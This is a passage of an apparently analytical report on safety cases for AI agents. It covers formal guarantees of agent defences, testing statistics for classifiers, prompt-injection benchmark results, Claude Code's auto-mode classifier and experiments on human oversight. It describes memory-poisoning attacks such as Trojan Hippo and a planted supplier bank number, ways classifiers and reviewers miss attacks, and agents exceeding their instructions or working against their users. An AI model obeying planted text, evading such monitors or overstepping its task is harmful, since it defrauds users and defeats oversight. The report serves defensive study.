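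A classifier can work exactly as its developers intended and still make mistakes, so the design alone cannot guarantee any property that depends on the classifier's answers. A safety case has to give an error rate for each such property. That rate comes from a sample of attacks, whereas a real attacker looks for inputs that the sample missed. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that someone who understands the content classifier could write text for its blind spots. The classifier also reads text from strangers, which is the same weakness that led them to keep the agent's own model out of the trusted base.

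Adding a second classifier may help less than it seems to. Suppose each classifier misses 5% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.25% of attacks get past both. But if both use the same model, and the same wording causes both to miss an attack, 5% get past both in a common-cause failure. Zou and colleagues argue that their layers examine different features, but they say that a classifier's failure could cascade across the system, and they have not measured how often the layers fail together.

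A classifier's mistakes leave the guarantee of fixed rules intact if it can only reject calls the rules have already allowed, but break it if it can approve calls the rules would have stopped. AgentKernel's second classifier falls between the two. It decides cases the rules cannot settle, and its approval can let a call go ahead only if the call stays within the agent's signed permissions.

A safety case for AgentKernel should therefore claim separately that the tool never exceeds the agent's signed permissions and that it acts only when the user's task calls for it. Only the claim about the user's task needs an error rate for the classifier. Zou and colleagues suggest investigating whether fixed checks could replace the second classifier, which would make the trusted base smaller and easier to assess.

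### PerMIT

PerMIT can also let a language model make security decisions, but its theorems hold whether or not those decisions are right. Jiang and colleagues designed it for agents that keep memories between sessions. In an attack called Trojan Hippo, a single malicious tool result plants text in such an agent's memory, and the text takes effect in a later session.

Like CaMeL, this design uses two models. The protected model chooses actions but cannot read untrusted memories. Instead, it receives a handle, a reference it can pass on without seeing the content. The content must pass a gate before the protected model can read it or send it to a sensitive tool. The gate displays the exact text, its source and the user's original instruction, and a person, a language model or both decide whether to accept the text.

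Under the first theorem, Action Integrity, every argument reaching a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or a value the user endorsed for that exact tool. The second, Reasoning Integrity, applies to two runs that start alike and have the same user input but different untrusted memories. If the displays and the decisions are the same in both runs, so is the agent's behaviour. Untrusted memory can therefore influence the agent only through something PerMIT displayed. Both theorems assume that the software labels sources correctly, keeps stored text unchanged and displays it faithfully. The proof assistant Lean has checked the core proofs for the single-user case.

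The theorems do not establish that anyone's approval was sensible. The proofs also assume that what the user types is independent of what is on the screen. Suppose an attacker plants a note giving a new bank account number for a supplier, and the user sees it in a preview and types the number into the next instruction. PerMIT treats the number as trusted because the user typed it, so Action Integrity still holds even though the money goes to the attacker. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this kind of influence. PerMIT does not prevent it, but it records every display, so an investigator could trace what happened.

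The list of remaining risks has 11 entries. A user might approve a recipient and a message separately without ever approving that message for that recipient. A sensitive tool that takes no arguments, such as one that deletes all backups, automatically satisfies Action Integrity because there is nothing to check. The gate displays every item in a batch, but the user may not read them all. A separate index of 18 attacks and limitations lists whether the design addresses each one, the relevant result or rule, and the remaining risk.

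The researchers tested PerMIT against Trojan Hippo attacks with four language models. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded between 0% and 80% of the time, depending on the model and the type of memory. The results with PerMIT depended on who operated the gate:

| Who decides at the gate | Attack success | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (it accepts everything) | 0–10% | 86–96% |
| A simulated user who is always right | 0% | 86–96% |
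| The agent's own model | 0% | 79–90% |
| One of two small language models | 0% | 50–80% |

The first row suggests that much of the protection comes from hiding untrusted memories from the protected model. The zeros are weaker evidence than they look. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack even without a defence, so its results provide little evidence about PerMIT. No real users operated the gate, and Jiang and colleagues leave open how it would perform against attackers who adapt their text to the model making the decisions.

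PerMIT can also pool approvals, so that once enough users have endorsed a shared memory, others can use it without confirming it themselves. Their safety then depends on the endorsers' judgement. For one illustrative setting, the researchers calculate that a poisoned entry has at most a 0.896% chance of acceptance per attempt, but this bound relies on assumed rates at which reviewers spot poison. They acknowledge that it is of no use against a falsehood that no honest reviewer can recognise.

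### The same four conditions

These designs defend against different attacks, but similar conditions keep appearing outside their guarantees:

| Condition | CaMeL | Faramesh | AgentKernel | PerMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct policy | Somebody must write a sound policy for each tool | Excludes policy correctness | Assumes correct permission limits | Does not judge combinations of approved values |
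| Honest tools | Needs accurate descriptions of tool results | Excludes flaws inside tools | Confines bad tools, but relies on their declared permissions | Distrusts tool results until someone approves them |
| No bypass | The interpreter must make every call | The checkpoint must be on every route | The adapters must be the only routes | All use of memory must go through its interface |
| Attentive users | Trusts the request and may ask for confirmation | Leaves the approval process to others | May ask a person about doubtful actions | Counts approvals as correct and typing as independent |

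Excluding policy is reasonable, since a researcher cannot know which suppliers a company should pay. But it means that a company that installs any of these systems still lacks a substantial part of its safety argument. In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) similarly offer no formal safety guarantees for their system for running agents, and state that deployers still need secure tools, careful policies and defences in the model itself.

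The condition about bypass is the easiest to misread, because Faramesh and AgentKernel present it as both a guarantee and an assumption. Their mechanisms can control only the routes that pass through them. Somebody else has to find and close any other routes, such as access to a bank account through a password left in a file. The condition about users is harder to meet, especially because people who receive many approval requests may start accepting them without reading them.

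### Finding and using the limits

Faramesh's limits are the easiest to copy into a safety case, because one short passage lists the trusted components, assumptions and non-goals. A deployer would still have to add the tools that enforce Faramesh's decisions to the safety case, along with further exclusions from the abstract and the evaluation. Zou and colleagues state plainly that violating any of their listed assumptions voids the corresponding guarantees. However, the limits of their design are spread over three sections, and only the last includes the classifiers in the trusted computing base.

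PerMIT gives the most complete account of what it does not guarantee. The account is in a supplement that begins on page 115, but a guide at the front links to it. Its entries refer to numbered theorems and rules, so an engineer would need considerable time to work out what each one means for a particular company. Some of the most useful information about CaMeL's costs and failures comes from later papers by other researchers, so a deployer who read only the original paper would miss it.

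None of the four consistently specifies who must make each condition true. Zou and colleagues call closing other routes a "deployment responsibility", a term that doesn't identify who is responsible. The railway standard would require the condition to have a named receiver and a hazard. A company using AgentKernel could turn the condition into "no program in the agent's container holds a bank password" and assign it to the team that runs the containers. The team could check this by searching for passwords and trying to make a payment without using the adapters.

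The company cannot turn PerMIT's assumption about typing into a check like this, because nobody can verify that what a manager types is independent of what is on the screen. It could instead make the payment tool take account numbers only from the supplier register. A manager copying a planted note into an instruction would then no longer be enough to redirect a payment. The payment would depend on the register being correct, which the finance staff can audit.

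## What testing can show about the components a guarantee depends on

Finance staff can audit a supplier register line by line, but nobody can read through a language model, or a classifier that looks for malicious text, and find the inputs it will get wrong. A company usually cannot inspect an outside service at all. Whoever relies on such a component has to test it on inputs with known answers and count its mistakes. The count supports a claim about how often the component fails, though often a weaker claim than it first appears to support.

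### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the payment agent's developers give its model n past invoices, and it matches every one to the right supplier. If the model gets a proportion p of such invoices wrong and the trials are independent, the probability of a clean result is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, the developers can rule out any p that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The boundary is where:

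(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the developers can claim a failure rate below about 0.03%, but after only 300 they can claim no more than that it is below 1%. One failure in 10,000 trials raises the first bound to about 0.047%.

The true rate may be far below the bound, but the test cannot show that. A company that handles 50,000 invoices a year and relies on 10,000 error-free trials should plan for up to 15 wrong matches a year.

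The same arithmetic applies to an audit. If finance staff check 300 register entries at random and find them all correct, they can say that fewer than 1% of entries are wrong. This helps against typing errors but much less against fraud, because a fraudster needs to alter only one entry and can then send invoices that use it.

### When the bound loses force

The calculation assumes independent trials. A fixed filter, such as one that searches for certain words, always gives the same answer to the same input. If testers run 100 messages through it 100 times each, they have 10,000 results but only 100 independent trials, so the bound is 3% instead of 0.03%. A language model's answers to the same input can vary, so testers learn something from repeats, but usually less than from new inputs.

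The tests also have to resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that the reliability of conventional software is always specific to an environment, and they knew of no way to predict it in one environment from tests in another.

An attacker changes the environment on purpose. A filter might miss only one message in 10,000, but an attacker who finds that message can send it every time. Even an unskilled attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 0.03% chance of success, 1,000 attempts have a 26% chance of at least one success.

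Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, show that repeated attempts can make prompt injection much more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. The attempts on the graphical interface were not independent, because independent attempts at 17.8% would have passed 78.6% after eight tries. Some targets probably resisted almost every attempt while others failed after a few, so neither the single-attempt rate nor the formula for independent attempts describes any one target well.

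Finally, a test result applies only to the version tested. As Lee and colleagues noted, a supplier can update a model without asking the companies that use it. A good record of past updates is only limited evidence that the next one will be harmless. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded n times out of n. If an observer starts with no opinion about the method and treats each use as an independent trial, the probability that the next use succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, after ten harmless updates, the next has a one in 12 chance of causing trouble. Real updates are not independent trials, but ten updates is still a small sample.

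### Very high reliability

Testing takes too long to confirm very low failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered an aircraft system with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

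Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion from a different direction. They asked what an observer who knows nothing else about a program should believe after it has run for t₀ hours without failing. With a suitable model of ignorance, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The program therefore has only an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it was tested. The chance of no failures is 95% only for a period one nineteenth as long as the test. By the same calculation, 10,000 decisions without a failure justify 95% confidence that roughly the next 526 will also be free of failures.

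Debugging does not solve the problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and those that remain are rare and slow to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. They also considered track records, proofs and combinations of evidence, and found that these helped but were not enough. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a general standard for the safety of electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but states that it can hardly demonstrate the very highest levels.

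Most agents do not need to be as reliable as aircraft flight controls, and they can be easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing becomes feasible for a system that makes few decisions and can be tested much faster than it works in service. The payment agent may be such a system. To support a claim of fewer than one wrong match in a million, its developers would need 3 million trials without a wrong match. If each trial takes two seconds, 50 copies of the model could finish in about a day and a half. The obstacle is finding 3 million realistic invoices and knowing the correct match for each. If the developers generate the invoices automatically, they may lack the oddities that cause mistakes.

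This is a strong reason to move important properties into the design where possible, as with the £20,000 cap.

### The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic has published unusually detailed test results for a component that replaces human approvals. Claude Code, its coding agent, originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users accepted 93% of these requests and that people stop paying close attention when they have to approve so many. Auto mode hands most of these decisions to a classifier. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the approval rate as 97%.

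Some actions, such as reading files and editing files inside the project, go ahead without review by the classifier. Most others, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier, a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or tool results, which might contain an attacker's text. A quick first stage flags actions, erring towards blocking. A second stage reasons about the flagged actions and allows those it considers safe. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, control returns to the user.

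Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions in which the agent exceeded its instructions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

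The second stage makes the agent much less annoying to use but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is the most relevant because it comes from mistakes that agents had really made, but it rests on only 52 cases, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history.

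Before the August change, Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and Apollo then tested it on others that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, though Anthropic says the 7% should not be read as the miss rate on real traffic. Even this improvement introduced new failures, and Littlewood and Strigini warned that most reliability models leave out that possibility.

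A larger experiment compared the classifier with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few dozen, the 89% is much less precise than it would be with 1,053 different commands.

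Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work.

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test of 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios in managing software systems, in which auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions. Many of the missed actions were file edits, which never reached the classifier. This is partly a failure of complete mediation, which a better classifier would not fix. The 81% does not contradict the 17%, because the two figures measure different things. The 81% is probably more relevant to a company that uses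 an agent to manage servers, and the 17% to one that uses it to write ordinary code.

Anthropic itself recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Prompt-injection results for leading models

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested several models on 72 prompt-injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Anthropic commissioned the work but did not see the scenarios beforehand. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives other figures for Claude Opus 5. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) report OpenAI's own results for its models.

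| Model and setting | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, with auto mode | Trajectory Labs | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, without auto mode | Trajectory Labs | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with automatic review | Trajectory Labs | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with full access | Trajectory Labs | 19.03% |
| Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent | 129 scenarios | 0% |
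| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's tests | 2.87% |

These rates are far lower than those of a year or two ago. But GPT-5.6 Sol has three different rates in the table, and Opus 5 has both 0% and 2.0%, so a rate means little unless the reader knows which test produced it. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use.

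When no attacks succeed, a test can only put an upper bound on the success rate. Each Claude model faced 720 attempts with auto mode on. If these were independent, the bound is about 0.42%. If the ten attempts at each scenario were really one trial repeated, only 72 trials remain and the bound is about 4.1%. The right bound is probably somewhere in between. For the 129 browser scenarios, the bound is about 2.3%. Trajectory Labs had also optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the test shows how well the newer models resist attacks developed for that model. An attacker who could practise on the newer models might do better.

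Results from PromptArmor, a security company, give some reason to expect this. The company reports that attacks in its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, succeeded against leading models from every provider covered, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. It knew of no other benchmark that had succeeded against that model. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses, but a successful attack is easier to confirm than the absence of one.

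Results like these go out of date quickly. Anthropic mentions in a footnote that OpenAI had released a new version of its automatic review the week before, which could change the comparison. The July results for Fable 5 described an older version by November, when Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the documentation for Anthropic's next models in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

### When two safeguards miss the same attack

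Developers often respond to an imperfect safeguard by adding another. Suppose one filter misses a proportion a of attacks and a second misses a proportion b. If their mistakes are independent, both miss a × b. Without independence, all that follows from a and b is:

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both miss) ≤ min(a, b)

The upper limit holds because any attack that gets past both filters must get past the stronger one. If the filters have miss rates of 2% and 10% and their misses are independent, the combined miss rate is 0.2%. But if the weaker filter also misses everything the stronger one misses, it adds nothing and the combined rate stays at 2%.

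In a common-cause failure like this, the shared cause may be obvious, such as a single model behind both filters. Littlewood and Strigini describe a less obvious cause, which is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 90% of attacks are easy and each filter misses 1% of them, while 10% are hard and each filter misses half of them. Each filter then misses 5.9% of attacks overall. Even if the filters' mistakes are independent within each group, about 2.5% of all attacks get past both filters, about seven times the 0.35% you would get by multiplying their overall miss rates.

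Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers happens to provide a real example. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person approved and that people blocked six that auto mode allowed. The other two numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Person refused | Person approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

If people and the auto mode classifier had failed independently, both would have missed about 100 of the same commands. They both missed 110, and the maximum possible was 116. People refused 13.6% of the commands overall but only 5% of those that auto mode allowed. A person clicking through requests would therefore have caught few of the commands this classifier missed, and fewer than the person's overall record would suggest. This is probably because some commands looked more ordinary than others to both people and the classifier.

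Software engineers found the same pattern decades ago. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which programmers wrote 27 versions of one program and the researchers ran them all on a million inputs. Versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, still find clear evidence that using different versions improves reliability somewhat compared with a single version, but the size of the improvement cannot be assumed.

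Developers can reduce shared causes of failure through design, as Anthropic did by hiding tool results from its classifier. They can also measure the combined rate by running both safeguards on the same attacks and counting those that get past both. To support the 0.2% in the example above, they would need about 1,500 independent attacks with no joint misses. For very low rates, this method has the same limits as testing a single component. Butler and Finelli point out that two programs could fail together once in 100,000 hours and still show no joint failure in a year of testing, which might tempt engineers to assume they fail independently.

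### What to record for a tested component

A conditional property that rests on tests needs more than the sentence "the classifier works" or a percentage. Its entry in a statement of guarantees should let a reader see which component the evidence is about and when it stops applying. For the payment agent's matching of invoices to suppliers, an entry might look like this:

| Field | Illustrative entry |
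|---|---|
| Component version | The exact model version, its instructions and its settings |
| Test conditions | 3,000 different invoices from the past year, drawn at random, with no attackers |
| Bound | No wrong matches, so below 0.1% at 95% confidence if the trials are independent |
| Expiry | Six months after the test |
| Trigger for retesting | A new model version, changed instructions, a new type of invoice or any wrong match in service |

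The 0.1% applies only "with no attackers", so it would not cover invoices written to mislead the model. Resistance to those needs a separate entry with its own test. If the company relies on two safeguards together, the entry should give their measured joint miss rate or, without one, claim no more than the better safeguard achieves alone.

The expiry date protects against gradual changes that trigger nothing. Choosing it takes judgement, because no formula gives the time at which invoices or attackers will have changed too much. The trigger works only if somebody finds out about the change, and a supplier may not announce every update. The company can ask for notice in its contract and run a fixed set of invoices through the model each day. If an update raises the rate of wrong matches to 1%, a set of 300 independent invoices has about a 95% chance of revealing at least one wrong match.

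## How reliably people oversee agents

A company can test a model on 300 invoices every morning, but it can't run that many tests on the manager who approves new suppliers. A safety case that relies on the manager may therefore describe the approval step but omit how well people perform it.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) tested software that holds a robot's riskier actions until a person approves them. The software blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval, and without it every such request went ahead. But the approvals in the test were random, and the paper states that it did not evaluate human judgement. The test is therefore evidence that no high-risk action runs without approval, but not that approved actions are safe.

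The payment agent's safety case needs the same separation. Engineers can test the approval step without involving a manager, but a claim that it lets through only genuine suppliers needs evidence about managers' decisions. A safety case can usually show at most that people with specified training, workload and information caught a measured share of the problems in a specified test.

### Conditions for effective oversight

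*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) argues that an overseer is effective only if four conditions hold. The overseer needs causal power (the ability to change what the system does) and epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation and of what stepping in would do). The overseer also needs self-control, which a severely sleep-deprived person may lack, and the intention to do the job properly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that an intervention must still be available and must address the risk at that moment.

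To have epistemic access, the manager needs information that does not come from the agent. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person in the loop does not provide meaningful control if they receive the wrong evidence or arrive after the consequential change. If the manager sees only the agent's summary of a supplier's paperwork, a forgery that convinces the agent will also convince the manager. Calling the supplier on a number from a public company register would be a more independent check. The Welsh signallers had no such check, because their screen used the same software as the process they were supposed to verify.

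The manager also needs time, since calling 60 new suppliers at ten minutes each would take ten hours. The manager needs competence too, because someone who has never seen a forged bank letter may not know what to look for. The manager must be able to refuse a supplier without a colleague overriding the decision, and must do so before the money leaves. Acting in time is harder with agents because, as *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) argues, they act quickly across many systems and a small mistake can cascade.

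Many people who oversee agents do most of their checking after the agent finishes. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), software developers reported little live monitoring. They set limits and revised plans before the agent started, then reviewed the finished work. Later review suits unreleased code, but it may come too late to stop a mistaken payment.

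### Automation bias

Researchers studied similar problems long before language models. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military. The review distinguished complacency, a tendency to rely on the automation, from automation bias, a tendency to adopt its advice without independently checking it. It attributed both to people giving less attention to whatever a machine already handles, so telling them to be careful may not help much.

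Newer work largely supports this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. People were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI.

People don't always accept a machine's advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. One group showed automation bias, meaning they switched to the AI's incorrect advice, in 9.0% of cases, and the other group did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they switched to incorrect advice. The experiment did not test another form of automation bias, in which people miss a problem because the system fails to mention it. People overseeing agents face something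 closer to this second form, since a request to approve a payment seldom includes a warning that the payment is fraudulent.

### Experiments with people overseeing agents

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or refuse 12 actions each. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals from supplier invoices. A malicious instruction in a vendor's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

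Half of the actions broke the user's instructions. Each of four interfaces had 20 reviewers:

| What reviewers saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
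| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Rearranging the information reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so rearranging it may not have helped. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with each of the two fullest interfaces.

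In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people without a software background allowed many actions that went beyond an agent's task, even when they decided on every action. The 113 participants supervised the agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went too far. Those who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. A second group decided on only ten actions, including all seven that went too far, while a model handled the routine ones. This group blocked 53.9%. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and blocked about 40%. Its adjusted rate was 20.1 percentage points below that of the first group (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1).

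Participants could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, so the rules themselves caused few of them. Yan later added participants to this group alone, so the comparison is not fully randomised. Some approvals may reflect what people wanted. Of the 34 people who decided on everything, 30 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which is hard to call a failure of oversight. Excluding that action raises their blocking rate to about 68%. But 12 of the 34 also let the agent read private messages that the task did not require.

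Checking finished work is difficult even for people with relevant skills. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's programs contained a defect that passed the visible checks. Participants had been told that those checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed just 28 of 71 such defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

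Programming skill helped people fix the hidden defects. The six beginners fixed 17% of them and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups are small. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They were not typing for 62% of the time on successful tasks and 43% on unsuccessful ones, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Many clicks and keystrokes in a log are therefore poor evidence of careful review.

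A fluent account of the agent's work can mislead people. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on 12 people. With it, people found errors faster (Hedges' *g* = 0.65, a difference in standard deviations), but their accuracy barely changed (*g* = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (*g* = 0.85).

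Detection was far lower when an attacker had made the agent work against its user. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people use a compromised agent for realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate. Only 8.6% noticed the deception.

The studies used different tasks and definitions of success, so averaging their results would be meaningless. The results probably differ partly because of how often problems occurred and whether people knew to look for them. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers only had to review, and half of what they saw was unsafe. In Anthropic's experiment, testers were busy coding when a single dangerous command appeared, and few refused it. A manager who sees one fake supplier a year is probably closer to the testers' situation, so a safety case that used the 76% detection rate from Hossain and colleagues' best interface would likely overstate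 how reliably the manager would catch fake suppliers.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop examining requests after receiving too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that failures in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

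High approval rates, such as the 97% Anthropic reports for Claude Code, may reflect fatigue but do not prove it, because most requests may have been harmless. A better test would be to plant the same dangerous request early in some sessions and late in others. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers, proposes as a hypothesis for future work that people review requests less closely as they receive more of them in a session.

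Yan's results give little evidence that cutting the number of requests helps in the short term, though it might help over a long working day. The group that made ten decisions blocked slightly less than the group that made 18. A session of about 11 minutes may be too short to cause much fatigue, and people who saw fewer requests may have assumed that the model had already vetted those requests.

### Does oversight weaken the overseer?

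Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people oversee agents less reliably the more they use them. They start from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation": as a machine takes over routine work, its operator gets less practice and loses track of the situation, but still has to step in when something unusual happens. Agents also produce plans, tool calls and explanations faster than a person can evaluate them, so overseers turn to shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests.

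Mitchell and colleagues summarise this as "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that developers may train later systems on users' approvals. If tired users approve any plan that reads smoothly, this training could favour confident, simplified plans that are easier to approve but harder to judge.

The evidence is stronger for lapses of attention than for a lasting loss of skill. For loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely on research into other kinds of automation, people's own reports, and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Dissanayake and colleagues found no association between experience with AI agents and success at fixing hidden defects. This suggests that using agents does not by itself make people better at checking them, but it doesn't show that their skills have declined. Following the same reviewers for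 a year or two, with some regularly working unaided, would be a much better test of whether skills decline.

Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies. They draw these mainly from earlier research on automation and AI advice, and most still lack direct tests on people who oversee agents:

| Remedy | Example for the payment agent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The manager records an opinion of the supplier before seeing the agent's | Earlier research on AI advice supports it, but users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance |
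| Decision design | Software checks bank details first, and related requests arrive together | Hossain and colleagues found fewer unsafe approvals with better information, but Yan found more with rules set in advance |
| Behavioural monitoring | The company tracks review times and plants known fakes | Dissanayake and colleagues found that successful reviews took nearly twice as long |
| Training and exercises | Managers regularly vet suppliers without the agent | Dissanayake and colleagues found that programming skill helped, but did not test such exercises |
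| Workload and scheduling | Managers take breaks and rotate between tasks | Research on fatigue makes it plausible, but there seems to be no trial with agents |
| Role design | The person who approves a supplier gains nothing from the purchase | The case rests mainly on reasoning about incentives |

Feedback may also help. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their first results. Practice could explain some of the improvement. When a hidden defect came directly after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When a correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The samples are small, but they suggest that seeing a failure improves attention only briefly.

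Planting known errors is the most useful remedy for a safety case because it directly measures how often the reviewer catches them. Suppose a company slips 50 fake suppliers into the manager's queue over a year and the manager catches 40. The measured catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 90%. To show that the manager misses fewer than 1%, the manager would have to catch about 300 fakes in a row, which would take nearly six years at one a week. The fakes also have to be as convincing as a real fraudster's, and a manager who sees one every week may become more alert than usual. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results for other purposes.

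They answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that judging a web page is much easier than following a plan while an agent carries it out. The second is that better tools will solve the problem. They partly agree, but point out that explanations can mislead and that no interface can fix an exhausting schedule. The third is that well-aligned systems will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this assumes advances nobody has demonstrated.

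The case for better tools seems stronger than their reply suggests, since Hossain and colleagues' reviewers approved far fewer unsafe actions when they had more information. Software can also take over some reviews. Anthropic's classifier did much better than its testers, so a company choosing between the two would have good reason to prefer the classifier for routine commands. Mitchell and colleagues mention automated "guardian agents" only as monitors and assistants for the human overseer.

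### Blame without control

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes a related danger, in which a person is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little real control over it. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

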